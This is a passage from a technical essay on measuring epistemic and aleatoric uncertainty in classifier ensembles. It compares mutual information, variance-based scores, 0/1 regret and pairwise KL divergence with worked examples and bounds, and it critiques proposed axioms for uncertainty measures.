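With two classes, p₁ and p₂ have equal variance, so the formula becomes Var(p₁) / (2 p̄₁p̄₂). Since p̄₁p̄₂ is the total variance of the outcome, mutual information in nats is roughly half the epistemic share of that variance.

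| | Epistemic share of the variance | Approximation (bits) | Exact value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 19% | 0.137 | 0.147 |
| Input 2 | 4% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Input 3 | 10% | 0.074 | 0.089 |

The approximation gives the correct order and accounts for most of the threefold difference. At input 3, class 1 contributes 0.066 of the 0.074 bits.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, derived an earlier version without the division by p̄_k. They expanded the logarithm instead of the entropy and found that the leading term is the sum of the variances. They wanted to explain why the variance of softmax outputs, a rather ad hoc score, worked fairly well for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Their leading term is 0.02 nats at both input 2 and input 3, which is almost exactly right at input 2 but a third of the true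 value at input 3.

In regression, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) notes that the variance of the means loosely matches mutual information when each network's prediction is close to Gaussian with roughly constant variance. When the noise differs between inputs, the two scores can rank them in opposite orders. The five distance estimates from earlier had a variance of 0.02 and a noise variance of 0.09, which gave 0.145 bits of mutual information. An input with a variance of 0.04 between estimates and a noise variance of 1 has twice the epistemic uncertainty under squared loss, but only about 0.03 bits of mutual information.

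### When the approximation fails

The formula becomes unreliable when the networks' deviations are large compared with p̄_k. Suppose each of ten networks assigns probability 1 to one of two classes. The variance of each class's probability is then p̄₁p̄₂, so the formula gives 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, however the networks split. The exact value is 1 bit if they split five to five and 0.47 bits if they split nine to one. If there are a thousand networks and only one differs from the rest, the exact value is 0.011 bits.

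Because ln z ≤ z − 1, the exact value is at most twice the approximation, but it can be a tiny fraction of the approximation.

Toure and Stephens suggest a warning sign, the size of the third-order term relative to the second-order term:

|m₃| / (3 p̄_k Var(p_k)),

where m₃ is the average cubed deviation of p_k from its mean. In their experiments they distrust the formula when this ratio exceeds 0.3. For the rare class in the nine-to-one split it is 2.7, so the warning works. But it is zero for the five-to-five split, where the formula is 28% too low, and zero at input 3, where it is 17% too low. In both cases the deviations are symmetric, so the third-order term vanishes and the error comes from later terms. A high ratio is a good reason for distrust, while a low one guarantees little.

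Adding the third-order term to the score doesn't solve the problem, because it can make a class's contribution negative. In the nine-to-one split, the rare class would contribute −0.75 nats. The exact mutual information can be computed from the same forward passes with almost no extra computation, so the formula is probably more useful for explaining a ranking than for computing one.

### Low mutual information limits the 0/1 score

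The scores can reverse each other's order, but they are not unrelated. A low mutual information guarantees a low 0/1 score. To see why, let c be the top class of p̄ and k the top class of network θ. The regret at θ, p_θ(k) − p_θ(c), splits into three parts:

[p_θ(k) − p̄(k)] + [p̄(k) − p̄(c)] + [p̄(c) − p_θ(c)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because c is the top class of p̄. The other two add up to at most the L1 distance between the two predictions, Σ_j |p_θ(j) − p̄(j)|.

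Pinsker's inequality then connects this distance to log loss. As Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, state it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats is at least half the square of the L1 distance. The regret at θ is therefore at most √(2 D(p_θ ‖ p̄)). The posterior average of the divergence is the mutual information, so Jensen's inequality for the square root gives

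E under 0/1 loss ≤ √(2 × mutual information in nats).

For the three inputs the limits are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35, against actual scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.

A small change to the argument halves the limit. If we average the three brackets over the posterior first, the last one averages to zero, because p̄(c) is the average of p_θ(c). The rest is at most the average of p_θ(k) − p̄(k). This is a difference in the probability of a single class, so it cannot exceed half the L1 distance. The limit becomes √(mutual information / 2), which Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove in a different way in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*. At input 2 the limit is 0.1003 and the actual score is 0.1, so the limit could not be made much lower.

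The square root makes the guarantee weak. If the networks at input 2 gave 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the mutual information would be a hundred times smaller but the 0/1 score only ten times smaller. The mutual information must be below 0.0003 bits to guarantee that knowing the right network would add no more than one percentage point of accuracy. A score of 0.01 bits looks negligible but still allows a gain of nearly six points.

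Replacing log loss with another strictly proper loss would not remove the square root. Bao and Takatsu prove in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) that, for a broad class of these losses, no bound on the distance between two predictions can shrink faster than the square root of the regret. A square root also appears with the Brier score. With two classes, the 0/1 score is at most the standard deviation of the class 1 probability (the square root of its variance), and at input 2 the score and the standard deviation are both exactly 0.1.

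Xu and Raginsky's result also covers other bounded losses. If the loss always lies in an interval of width B, then E is at most B times √(mutual information / 2). The clinic's losses run from 0 to 4, so its limit at input 3 is 0.70, far above the actual 0.025. That generality is a decent argument for using mutual information as the default when the decision is not yet known. However, it only supports trusting low values, and only as far as one trusts the posterior.

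### No bound in the other direction

A 0/1 score of zero puts no useful limit on mutual information. Input 1, for example, has a 0/1 score of zero and 0.147 bits of mutual information. With two classes, an input with a 0/1 score of zero can have up to 0.32 bits. It reaches this maximum when 60% of the posterior gives class 1 a probability of 1 and the other 40% gives it a probability of 0.5.

With more classes, the mutual information can be arbitrarily large while the 0/1 score is zero. Suppose there are 1,001 classes and 1,000 equally likely networks. Each network puts probability 0.5 on class 1 and 0.5 on a class that no other network puts any probability on. Class 1 is tied for most probable under every network, so the 0/1 score is zero. But half the time the outcome is one of the other classes, which identifies the right network. The mutual information is therefore half of log₂ 1,000,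 or about 4.98 bits, and adding classes and networks in the same way increases it without limit.

### Total scores agree with two classes

The three totals in the first table rank the inputs in the same order because, with two classes, each depends only on the confidence m, the larger of the two probabilities in p̄. The totals are the entropy of (m, 1 − m), the variance m(1 − m), and 1 − m, and all three fall as m rises from 0.5 to 1.

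*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a longer list of scores, including several distances from the uniform distribution. The paper is about estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data, using a method that depends only on how a score orders the predictions.

The agreement holds only for losses that treat the two classes alike. The clinic's totals for the three inputs are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.44, so input 3 ranks above input 1. The agreement also does not extend to aleatoric uncertainty, which is an average over networks and so depends on more than p̄. For example, two networks might give class 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 1 for one input, and both give 0.8 for another. The average entropy is higher for the second input (0.72 bits against 0.5), but the aleatoric score under 0/1 loss is higher for the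 first (0.25 against 0.2).

With three classes the totals can disagree completely:

| Average prediction | Entropy (bits) | Gini impurity | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.37 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 1.18 | 0.465 | 0.3 |

The inputs rank differently in each column. The 0/1 total does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Entropy depends heavily on that spread, and Gini impurity depends on it less. Maaz and colleagues found only small differences when they used such scores to estimate the accuracy of text classifiers.

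### Which mismatches matter

With two classes and equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, the choice of score doesn't change how inputs rank by total uncertainty, and only thresholds need converting. For example, abstaining when confidence is below 0.7 is the same as abstaining when entropy is above 0.881 bits. The choice matters with more classes, and Hofman and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from matching the score to the loss when the loss was 0/1.

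For epistemic uncertainty, replacing mutual information with variance makes little difference if the average predictions are all in the middle of the range. With two classes and averages between 0.3 and 0.7, the factor that converts variance to mutual information varies by only 19%. At an average of 0.05, it is more than five times as large as at 0.5. The choice therefore matters most for rare classes, such as an uncommon disease, where variance can be very small even when the sampled predictions disagree seriously.

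Swapping either of them with the 0/1 score is riskier, especially when the 0/1 score is used where probabilities are needed. Someone who needs only class labels but ranks inputs by mutual information will waste effort on cases like input 1, where the label is already settled, but can still trust very low scores. Someone who needs probabilities but ranks by the 0/1 score can't rely on a low score in this way.

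## Several epistemic scores for one loss

Under log loss, at least three scores can measure epistemic uncertainty: mutual information, reverse mutual information and the expected pairwise KL divergence. They differ because regret compares the true distribution with the one the system reports, and a posterior gives more than one way to approximate each. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) classifies the scores by the approximation they use for each distribution.

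### The regret as a Bregman divergence

Let d(p, q) be the regret of acting on q when outcomes follow p. As in the clinic example, it is the height, at p, of the line that touches the generalized entropy H at q above H itself. With two classes and a smooth H, this gives

d(p, q) = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q) − H(p),

where p and q are the probabilities of class 1. With more classes, a gradient replaces the slope H′(q).

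Mathematicians call a function of this form a Bregman divergence. Log loss gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the three terms are 0.881 − 0.244 − 0.469 = 0.168 bits, the same value as before. The Brier score gives the sum of squared differences between the two distributions' class probabilities. Bregman divergences other than squared distances (weighted or not) are not symmetric, so it matters which argument is the truth and which is the report.

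### Two choices and four results

Nobody knows the true distribution. One can draw a network from the posterior to play its part and average the regret over draws, or one can use p̄. The same two options exist for the prediction that the system deploys. For two equally likely networks that give class 1 the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the results under log loss are, in bits:

| Deployed prediction | Stand-in for the truth | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Name of the epistemic score |
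|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p̄ | sampled network | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 | mutual information |
| p̄ | p̄ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 | none |
| sampled network | sampled network | 1.051 | 0.734 | 0.317 | expected pairwise KL divergence |
| sampled network | p̄ | 1.051 | 0.881 | 0.170 | reverse mutual information |

The total depends only on what the system deploys. Expected loss is linear in the true distribution, so the total is the same whether we average over sampled distributions or use their mean, p̄, as the truth. This choice only determines whether the mutual information, 0.147 bits, counts as epistemic or aleatoric.

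The pairwise score is the sum of mutual information and reverse mutual information. To prove it, take any report q. By linearity, the average of L(p_θ, q) over the posterior is L(p̄, q). Subtracting A from both sides extends the earlier identity for log loss to any loss:

𝔼_θ[d(p_θ, q)] = [L(p̄, q) − T] + [T − A] = d(p̄, q) + E.

Here T and A are the total and aleatoric uncertainty for a system that deploys p̄. If q is the prediction of a second network drawn independently from the posterior, and we also average over that draw, the left-hand side becomes the pairwise score, d(p̄, q) becomes the reverse score, and E does not change.

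The two networks form four equally likely pairs. Two of these pair a network with itself and have zero divergence. The other two have divergences of 0.531 and 0.737 bits, so the average over all four is 0.317 bits, which equals 0.147 + 0.170. If these two networks are the whole posterior, the average should include the pairs of a network with itself. If they are samples from a larger posterior, it should leave those pairs out, which makes it correct in expectation. Mutual information has no equally simple correction for small samples.

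The proof doesn't use the logarithm, so it also applies to the clinic example. If the clinic picked one of its five networks at random for each patient, it would wait 60% of the time and treat 40% of the time. Its expected regret would be 0.48, which is the 0.30 from before plus 0.18 from using a single network instead of the average.

### When the scores agree and when they separate

Under squared loss, the regret is the squared distance between two means, whichever of them is the truth. The first two scores therefore both equal the variance of the means, and the pairwise score is twice that variance, as Fishkov and colleagues also find. For the five distance estimates, the scores are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. All three rank inputs identically, but a threshold chosen for either of the first two has to be doubled for the pairwise score.

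Log loss behaves in much the same way when the networks' predictions are close. Alamri and colleagues prove that the pairwise score is then about twice the mutual information, with an error that shrinks faster than either score as the predictions converge. The ratio is 2.01 for predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, and 2.16 for 0.9 and 0.5.

Mutual information and the pairwise score can rank inputs differently when one network gives a class a very small probability. Suppose one network gives class 1 a probability of 0.25 and the other gives it 0.001. The mutual information is 0.134 bits, less than the 0.147 for the networks at 0.9 and 0.5, but the pairwise score is 0.522 bits, well above 0.317. If the smaller probability falls to one in a million, the mutual information rises only to 0.138 bits, while the pairwise score more than doubles to 1.15. At zero, the pairwise score is infinite.

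The cause is the reverse mutual information it contains, which is infinite whenever one network assigns zero probability to a class that another assigns positive probability. A softmax output is always positive in exact arithmetic, but rounding in a computer can make it zero. Programs often replace such zeros with a small constant, which then largely determines the score. In this example, the score is 1.15 bits with a constant of 10⁻⁶ and 2.39 bits with 10⁻¹².

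### The case for the pairwise score

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) argues that the pairwise score should replace mutual information. Its main objection is that mutual information compares each network with p̄, as if p̄ were the true distribution. Under the posterior, any of the networks could be the true one, but there may be no network with positive posterior probability that predicts p̄.

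Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has one button and two lights, one of them green. An observer knows that the same light will come on at every press but not which one, so the observer's belief is split equally between a probability of 0 for green and a probability of 1. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible here. The pairwise score is infinite, while mutual information is 1 bit.

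Very different posteriors can have the same mutual information. For instance, it is 0.531 bits if half of the posterior gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1. It is also 0.531 bits if 46.9% of the posterior gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 and the rest is split evenly between 0 and 1. The pairwise score is 1.27 bits in the first case and infinite in the second.

The experiments used photographs of objects from outside the training classes, and photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Across four ways of sampling networks, the pairwise score separated these from ordinary test images better than mutual information did in seven of eight comparisons. For ensembles of separately trained networks, the pairwise score and mutual information were nearly equal, at 0.718 and 0.717 on the first set and 0.880 and 0.890 on the second. Each figure is the probability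 that an unusual image gets a higher score than an ordinary one, and does not measure the regret of a prediction.

### What the system deploys

The objection about p̄ depends on which argument of the divergence one treats as the truth. Schweighofer and colleagues put the predicting model first and the truth second. Regret under log loss puts the truth first, so in D(p_θ ‖ p̄) each network is treated in turn as the truth, and p̄ is only the prediction the system reports. Mutual information does not require p̄ to be true, or even to be a prediction that any single network could make.

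Once someone says what the system reports, the expected regret follows. For the same two networks:

| What the system reports | Expected regret (bits) |
|---|---|
| The average of the probabilities, p̄ | 0.147 |
| The softmax of the averaged logits | 0.156 |
| Network 2 every time (0.5) | 0.266 |
| One network picked at random | 0.317 |
| Network 1 every time (0.9) | 0.368 |

Logits are the numbers that a classifier feeds into the softmax. Averaging the two networks' logits gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.7. This is equivalent to taking a normalized geometric mean of their predictions, and many people combine ensembles this way. The pairwise score is right for a system that uses a new random network for each prediction, such as one that runs a single dropout pass per input. Reverse mutual information, 0.170 bits, is how much averaging the ensemble's predictions reduces the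 expected loss compared with picking one network at random.

The infinite score for the button machine has the same explanation. A forecaster who reports "green" with certainty risks an infinite log loss, while one who reports 0.5 loses exactly 1 bit. The two posteriors with equal mutual information also have the same expected regret for a forecaster who reports p̄.

Kotelevskii and Panov, by contrast, conclude that no choice of stand-ins is always best for the epistemic part, since any of them can come out too high or too low at a given input. This is true, but any average can be too high or too low in an individual case. If the system deploys p̄ and the true weights are a draw from the posterior, mutual information is still right on average, and the other scores are not. Their argument for averaging the networks' entropies in the aleatoric part is also weak. It assumes that the true entropy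 never exceeds that of a plausible network, which is false whenever a network is overconfident.

Schweighofer and colleagues came back to the question in 2024 with a grid of nine scores, and concluded that the score should match the model that makes the prediction. They tested this with ensembles of ten networks on four image data sets, letting the system answer only its most certain cases and averaging the accuracy as the share of answered cases rose from half to all. When the system deployed p̄, this accuracy was 90.07% with mutual information, 89.78% with the pairwise score and 89.52% with the reverse score. That is the order one would expect from the regrets. But mutual information also led when the system picked a network at random (88.75%, against 88.48% for the pairwise score), where the pairwise score ought to have the advantage. Accuracy depends on noise as well as on regret, and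 on 0/1 loss instead of log loss, so the experiment is only a rough test of the argument. (Readers comparing it with Kotelevskii and Panov need to swap the roles of truth and prediction.)

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) starts from sampled truths and a deployed p̄, which leads to mutual information. It then splits the aleatoric part further. For example, a language model's answer to "Who won the race?" may be uncertain mainly because the user didn't specify the race. The paper defines specification uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning which question the user intended. Under log loss, this is also a mutual information, between the answer and the intended question. On 1,000 pairs of intact and damaged questions, this score was higher for a damaged question than for an intact one with probability 0.78,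 compared with 0.54 for the remaining aleatoric part and 0.52 for the epistemic part.

### Subjective risk

Alamri and colleagues object to listing every combination of stand-ins, because the list doesn't tell anyone which score to use. They derive the standard terms from a single quantity instead. An ordinary expected loss draws outcomes from the true distribution p* and scores the model's report. Their subjective risk draws outcomes from a network and scores p* as if it were the report. Under log loss, its posterior average is the three-part sum from earlier,

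𝔼_θ[L(p_θ, p*)] = D(p̄ ‖ p*) + E + A.

The first term is called the bias, the second the variance and the third the generalized entropy. Every strictly proper loss splits in the same way, with its own Bregman divergence and entropy, so mutual information and the variance-based scores are the same term under different losses.

Alamri and colleagues see the bias as a check against reality. The spread of the posterior doesn't reveal this bias, however large the spread is. The bias differs from the realized regret, which takes the same arguments in the opposite order. If class 1 is certain and p̄ gives it a probability of 0.7, the realized regret is 0.515 bits and the bias is infinite. With noise-free labels, the bias is infinite at every input where p̄ is less than fully certain of the right class, so it doesn't distinguish good forecasts from poor ones at those inputs.

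The loss alone also does not make mutual information the only possible score. For the ordinary expected loss of a randomly chosen network, the corresponding variance is the average divergence from the geometric mean to each network, which is 0.161 bits for the two networks. Alamri and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, but their derivation gives mutual information because they chose to draw outcomes from the model.

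### Disagreement as ignorance, noise or diversity

Alamri and colleagues also use subjective risk to argue that no formula is epistemic in itself. Suppose a team has trained the two networks and will deploy one of them, but hasn't decided which. The disagreement of 0.147 bits is then a separate term in the risk, caused by the open choice of model, and people would call it epistemic. If the team deploys the average instead, there is no choice left to make, and the risk is the bias plus the entropy of p̄, 0.881 bits. That entropy includes the disagreement, but people would usually call it aleatoric.

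In a third reading, the ensemble is the product of a random training set. The expected risk then contains the members' average bias, their average sensitivity to the training data, and the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, minus the members' disagreement. Because the disagreement is subtracted, Alamri and colleagues call it "diversity" and describe it as something to increase.

The general point seems right, and it fits the table of deployments above. The amounts are harder to accept, because subjective risk is the same for a randomly chosen network as for the average, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of averaging. The minus sign doesn't change this, because the entropy of the ensemble's prediction includes the same disagreement with a plus sign, and the two cancel. Averaging does lower the ordinary expected loss, from 1.051 to 0.881 bits when computed with the model's own probabilities.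 With averaged logits, the loss is 0.161 bits below the networks' mean loss whichever class occurs, even if both networks are badly wrong.

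## Whether the scores measure ignorance

In 2022, Wimmer and colleagues listed six properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and tested entropy and mutual information against them. They concluded that mutual information measures conflict between the plausible models more than it measures ignorance. This challenges the common reading of a high epistemic score as a sign of ignorance.

### Six properties

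The properties are about the second-order distribution at one input, or "belief" for short. With two classes, a belief is a distribution over p, the probability of class 1.

- **A0.** T, A and E are never negative.
- **A1.** E is zero when the belief puts all its weight on a single value of p.
- **A2.** E and T are highest when the belief is uniform, so that every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.
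- **A3.** Spreading the belief out without changing its mean never lowers E or T (weak version), or always raises them (strict version).
- **A4.** Moving the belief closer to p = 0.5 without changing its shape never lowers A or T (weak), or always raises them (strict).
- **A5.** Moving the belief without changing its shape leaves E the same.

According to Wimmer and colleagues, entropy fails the strict version of A3 as a measure of T, and mutual information fails A2, A3 and A5 as a measure of E. Running the same tests on the other two losses shows which failures are specific to entropy. All three losses satisfy A0 and A1. The rest, with squared loss applied to the probability of class 1, are:

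| Property | Cross-entropy | Squared | 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 for E | fails | fails | fails |
| A3 for E, weak | holds | holds | holds |
| A3 for E, strict | holds | holds | fails |
| A4 for A | fails | holds | fails |
| A5 for E | fails | holds | fails |

The table differs from Wimmer and colleagues on A3, for reasons given below. T depends on the belief only through its mean, so under every loss it fails the strict version of A3 and satisfies A2 only in the sense that all beliefs with a mean of 0.5 tie. Bülte and colleagues extended the axiomatic approach to regression, where cross-entropy loss already violates A0 because differential entropy can be negative.

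### The uniform belief

Statisticians have often used the uniform belief to represent complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues compare it with a belief that is split equally between p = 0 and p = 1. Someone with the split belief knows that the outcome is certain but not which outcome it is, and this is more than nothing. Yet the split belief has the higher epistemic score under every loss:

| Belief about p | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | 0/1 regret |
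|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.28 | 1/12 | 0.25 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |

No choice of loss would avoid this. Replacing each p in the uniform belief with a gamble that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise produces the split belief. Each gamble has mean p, so the replacement spreads the belief out without changing its mean, and by Jensen's inequality E cannot fall. E stays the same only if the generalized entropy H is a straight line, in which case E is zero for every belief.

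The same gamble shows that A2 and the strict version of A3 contradict each other. Strict A3 requires the split belief to score higher than the uniform one, which A2 forbids. No measure can satisfy both, so failing one of them is little reason to fault mutual information. Sale and colleagues, a group that includes Wimmer, later acknowledged that A2 is controversial in statistics and decision theory. Their own variance-based scores also violate A2 for E.

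Another weakness of A2 is that "uniform" depends on the scale. A belief that is uniform in p is not uniform in the log-odds of p. Many statisticians prefer to represent ignorance with the Jeffreys prior, which does not depend on the scale and puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its mutual information is 0.44 bits.

Still, the uniform belief is in one sense the more ignorant one, because it leaves more to learn about p, even though less of that matters for the next outcome. The difference would show if we could collect many labels at the same input. Under the split belief, the first label provides 1 bit of information by revealing p, and later labels add nothing. Under the uniform belief, the first label provides only 0.28 bits on average, but seven labels provide 1.03 bits, a hundred provide about 2.7, and the total has no upper limit.

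The larger numbers are also regrets. They are the epistemic uncertainty of a forecaster who must report a joint distribution over seven or a hundred outcomes at this input and is scored by log loss. Which belief scores higher therefore depends on how many outcomes the forecast covers. The usual mutual information covers one outcome and is a poor measure of everything the model has yet to learn about p.

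Wimmer and colleagues also find it counter-intuitive that T is 1 bit for both beliefs. They grant that one may argue the uncertainty about the outcome is the same. That argument seems decisive for someone forecasting a single outcome, because the best report is 0.5 in both cases, with the same expected loss.

### Moving a belief

For A5, Wimmer and colleagues compare two uniform beliefs of equal width, one on [0.3, 0.7] and one on [0.45, 0.85]. A third is added here to show what happens further out:

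| Uniform belief on | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | 0/1 regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.7] | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.1 |
| [0.45, 0.85] | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| [0.6, 1] | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0 |

Their paper gives 0.04 and 0.08 bits for the first two, which makes mutual information seem to double. Integrating the entropy exactly gives 0.0391 and 0.0434 bits, an increase of 11%, so the violation remains but is much smaller for this pair than the printed values imply.

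They add that if location matters at all, the belief on [0.3, 0.7] should have the higher epistemic score, since it has more weight near 0.5. It does under 0/1 loss, because only values of p on the other side of 0.5 from the mean contribute to the regret. Mutual information gives it the lower score, because under log loss the same gap between p and its mean adds more regret when one class is rare.

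A5 is much more restrictive than it looks. With two classes, it allows only squared loss or a multiple of it, apart from trivial losses for which E is always zero. When the networks' predictions are close together, E is about −½H″(p̄) times their variance, where H″ is the second derivative of the generalized entropy. For E to stay the same wherever the belief moves, H″ must be constant, so any nontrivial H is a parabola. Adopting A5 therefore makes sense if an error of 0.1 in a probability is equally bad everywhere, which a forecaster of rare diseases would probably dispute.

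A4 also favours squared loss. Suppose 30% of the belief is on p = 0.05 and 70% on p = 0.75. Lowering both values by 0.04 moves the mean from 0.54 to 0.50, but the average entropy falls from 0.654 to 0.632 bits, because entropy changes fastest near 0. A similar problem occurs with 0/1 loss when 60% of the belief is on 0.45 and 40% on 0.9. Lowering both values by 0.1 moves the mean from 0.63 to 0.53, but A falls from 0.31 to 0.29.

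### What is left of Proposition 4

Proposition 4 of the 2022 paper states that mutual information violates A3. The argument for this is a single example, and the paper's supplement contains no proof. The example moves from a belief with half its weight on 0.45 and half on 0.95 to the uniform belief on [0, 1]. The mean drops from 0.7 to 0.5, so this is not a mean-preserving spread and A3 doesn't apply. Mutual information also rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, whereas a violation would require it to fall. Wimmer and colleagues write that it "actually gets higher rather than lower".

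The proposition is false. A mean-preserving spread leaves T unchanged but lowers the average entropy, because entropy is strictly concave. Mutual information is T minus the average entropy, so it must rise, which satisfies even the strict version of A3.

Later work from the same group agrees. As mentioned earlier, Hofman and colleagues note that such a spread never lowers E. Sale and colleagues state the strict version of A3 as a theorem for an entropy score that they compute label by label and then add up. With two classes, the two labels contribute equally, so their epistemic score is exactly twice the mutual information. (The theorem does not exempt T, but it should, because T does not change.)

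A weaker objection still holds, which is that mutual information doesn't always increase when more hypotheses become plausible, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted E to do. It depends on how far the networks' predictions are from their average, not on how many different predictions they make. A belief with half its weight on 0.1 and half on 0.9 has 0.53 bits of mutual information, while the uniform belief, with the same mean and many more plausible values, has 0.28. Neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so A3 doesn't apply to the pair.

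The strict version of A3 does fail for 0/1 loss. Widening a uniform belief from [0.6, 0.8] to [0.55, 0.85] leaves E at zero, because every plausible network still predicts class 1.

### The dispute over additivity

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether T should equal A + E. They argue that ignorance is greatest before a model has seen any data, so an ideal T and an ideal E should both be at their maximum then. If both have the same maximum, say 1 bit, then A = T − E must be zero, even if the outcome is noisy. So T − E can at best be a lower bound on the true noise, and should approach it as data accumulate.

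They suggest treating T − E as a lower bound, letting T be less than the sum of A and E, or measuring the parts on different scales. In slides for the paper, Wimmer and colleagues make the stronger claim that A0–A5 rule out additivity for any finite amount of data. That claim is too strong, at least for the weak versions, because the argument also depends on the shared maximum. In a crude counterexample, A is always 1, E is 1 whenever the networks disagree at all, and T is A + E. These scores are useless, but they are additive and satisfy every weak property.

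The arithmetic is right given the premises, but the premise that E starts at its maximum under a uniform belief is A2 again, and no loss gives an E that satisfies A2. Under cross-entropy loss, the uniform belief has T = 1, A = 0.72 and E = 0.28, and there is no contradiction.

Sale and colleagues defend the sum with the same derivation from expected losses, which doesn't assume that noise and ignorance are independent.

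What the objection does show is that A is not the noise in the world. It is the model's average guess about the noise, and it changes with the data. Suppose a model starts with the uniform belief and sees 18 labels at one input:

| Labels seen | T | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 9 of each class | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 18 of class 1 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

With more data, A approaches the true noise, rising toward 1 bit if the outcome is a coin toss and falling toward zero if it is always class 1. Averaged over the labels the model expects, A stays at 0.72. A should fall when the labels turn out to be less noisy than the model first assumed. It fell in most of the image experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, which surprised them because they had expected it to rise with more data.

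A is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise, as they also point out. At the start, A is 0.72 bits for the model in the table, but the true noise could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, so it would be misleading to read 0.72 as a measurement of the noise.

### Ignorance or regret

Franc and Paplham respond to the critique only briefly. They suggest that the axioms may describe a different goal from theirs, since mutual information is the optimal score for their abstention rule under cross-entropy loss. This seems correct. They defend mutual information only as a score for deciding when to abstain, and do not claim that it measures ignorance.

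Alamri and colleagues go further and argue that uncertainty measures need no axioms, because they follow from a choice of model and a strictly proper loss. On this view, it is not a paradox that variance satisfies A5 while mutual information violates it, since the two scores come from losses with different shapes. The results for A5 above support this view, but it doesn't justify calling the scores measures of ignorance. If the score depends on the loss, the same posterior can give one user a large epistemic score and another user, with a different loss, a score of zero, which is strange for a measure of ignorance.

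Neither reply addresses the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information does not fit this definition either. Young constructs a case where all of the uncertainty is epistemic according to the score, but no amount of training data reduces it.

Suppose two equally plausible networks make identical predictions on every input the training process can supply, but predict opposite classes with certainty for images from a new type of scanner. The mutual information for such an image is 1 bit. It would stay at 1 bit after another million images from the old scanner, but a single labelled image from the new one would reduce it to zero. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the kinds of data one can acquire, and divides epistemic uncertainty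 into a part that more samples reduce and a part that only a different way of acquiring data reduces. This fits the earlier result that E is only an upper bound on the value of more data.

### Sets of probabilities

Wimmer and colleagues suspect that the more basic problem may be using a probability distribution to represent ignorance at all. A uniform distribution over p could represent either complete ignorance of p or the knowledge that p was drawn uniformly from [0, 1], as it would be if a factory produced coins with every possible bias in equal numbers. These very different states of knowledge give the same second-order distribution and hence the same T, A and E.

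One alternative is a credal set, a set of probability distributions with no weights on its members. With two classes, it can be an interval for p. Complete ignorance is the interval [0, 1], and certainty that a coin is fair is the single point 0.5. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe each interval by its midpoint and width. They treat widening the interval and shifting it towards 0.5 as two separate ways to increase uncertainty.

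Philosophers have defended unsharp beliefs of this kind for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* describes a betting account by Walley in which a person's degree of belief doesn't have to be a single number. Someone might, for example, pay up to 30 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, sell the same bet for 70 cents or more, and decline to trade at prices in between. A person with a sharp belief would have a single price at which they would either buy or sell the bet.

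An interval alone doesn't give an expected loss, so a decision needs another rule, such as choosing the report that minimises the largest possible regret. Under log loss, this rule gives a report of 0.5 for [0, 1], with a worst-case regret of 1 bit, the highest possible with two classes. Complete ignorance therefore gets the maximum score, as A2 was meant to ensure. But the pair of values {0, 1} also scores 1 bit, so the score still doesn't distinguish ignorance from a conflict between two certainties.

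Dropping the posterior weights also has a drawback. In the first photo example, five networks gave "dog" probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. The worst-case regret over that interval is 0.15 bits, and the mutual information is 0.07 bits. If a hundred more networks all gave 0.7, the mutual information would fall to 0.003 bits, while the worst-case regret would stay at 0.15. Someone who fears that the posterior weights are wrong may prefer the worst-case regret, but for someone who trusts them, it ignores most of the evidence.

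Wimmer and colleagues note that splitting uncertainty into parts is not necessarily simpler with sets. In the doctoral thesis *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer (2025) attributes many of the pitfalls to describing a complicated object with a single number, whatever the number is. Wimmer still keeps such numbers because they help people judge a model's reliability and because a rule such as "send this case to a human" needs a threshold.

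## When the model's estimate matches its real excess error

E matches the realized regret on average when the prior and the model are right and the posterior is exact. In practice, the prior may favour the wrong functions, the model class may not contain the true function, the approximate posterior may be too narrow or too wide, and five or ten samples may represent that posterior poorly.

### A fair coin and an exact posterior

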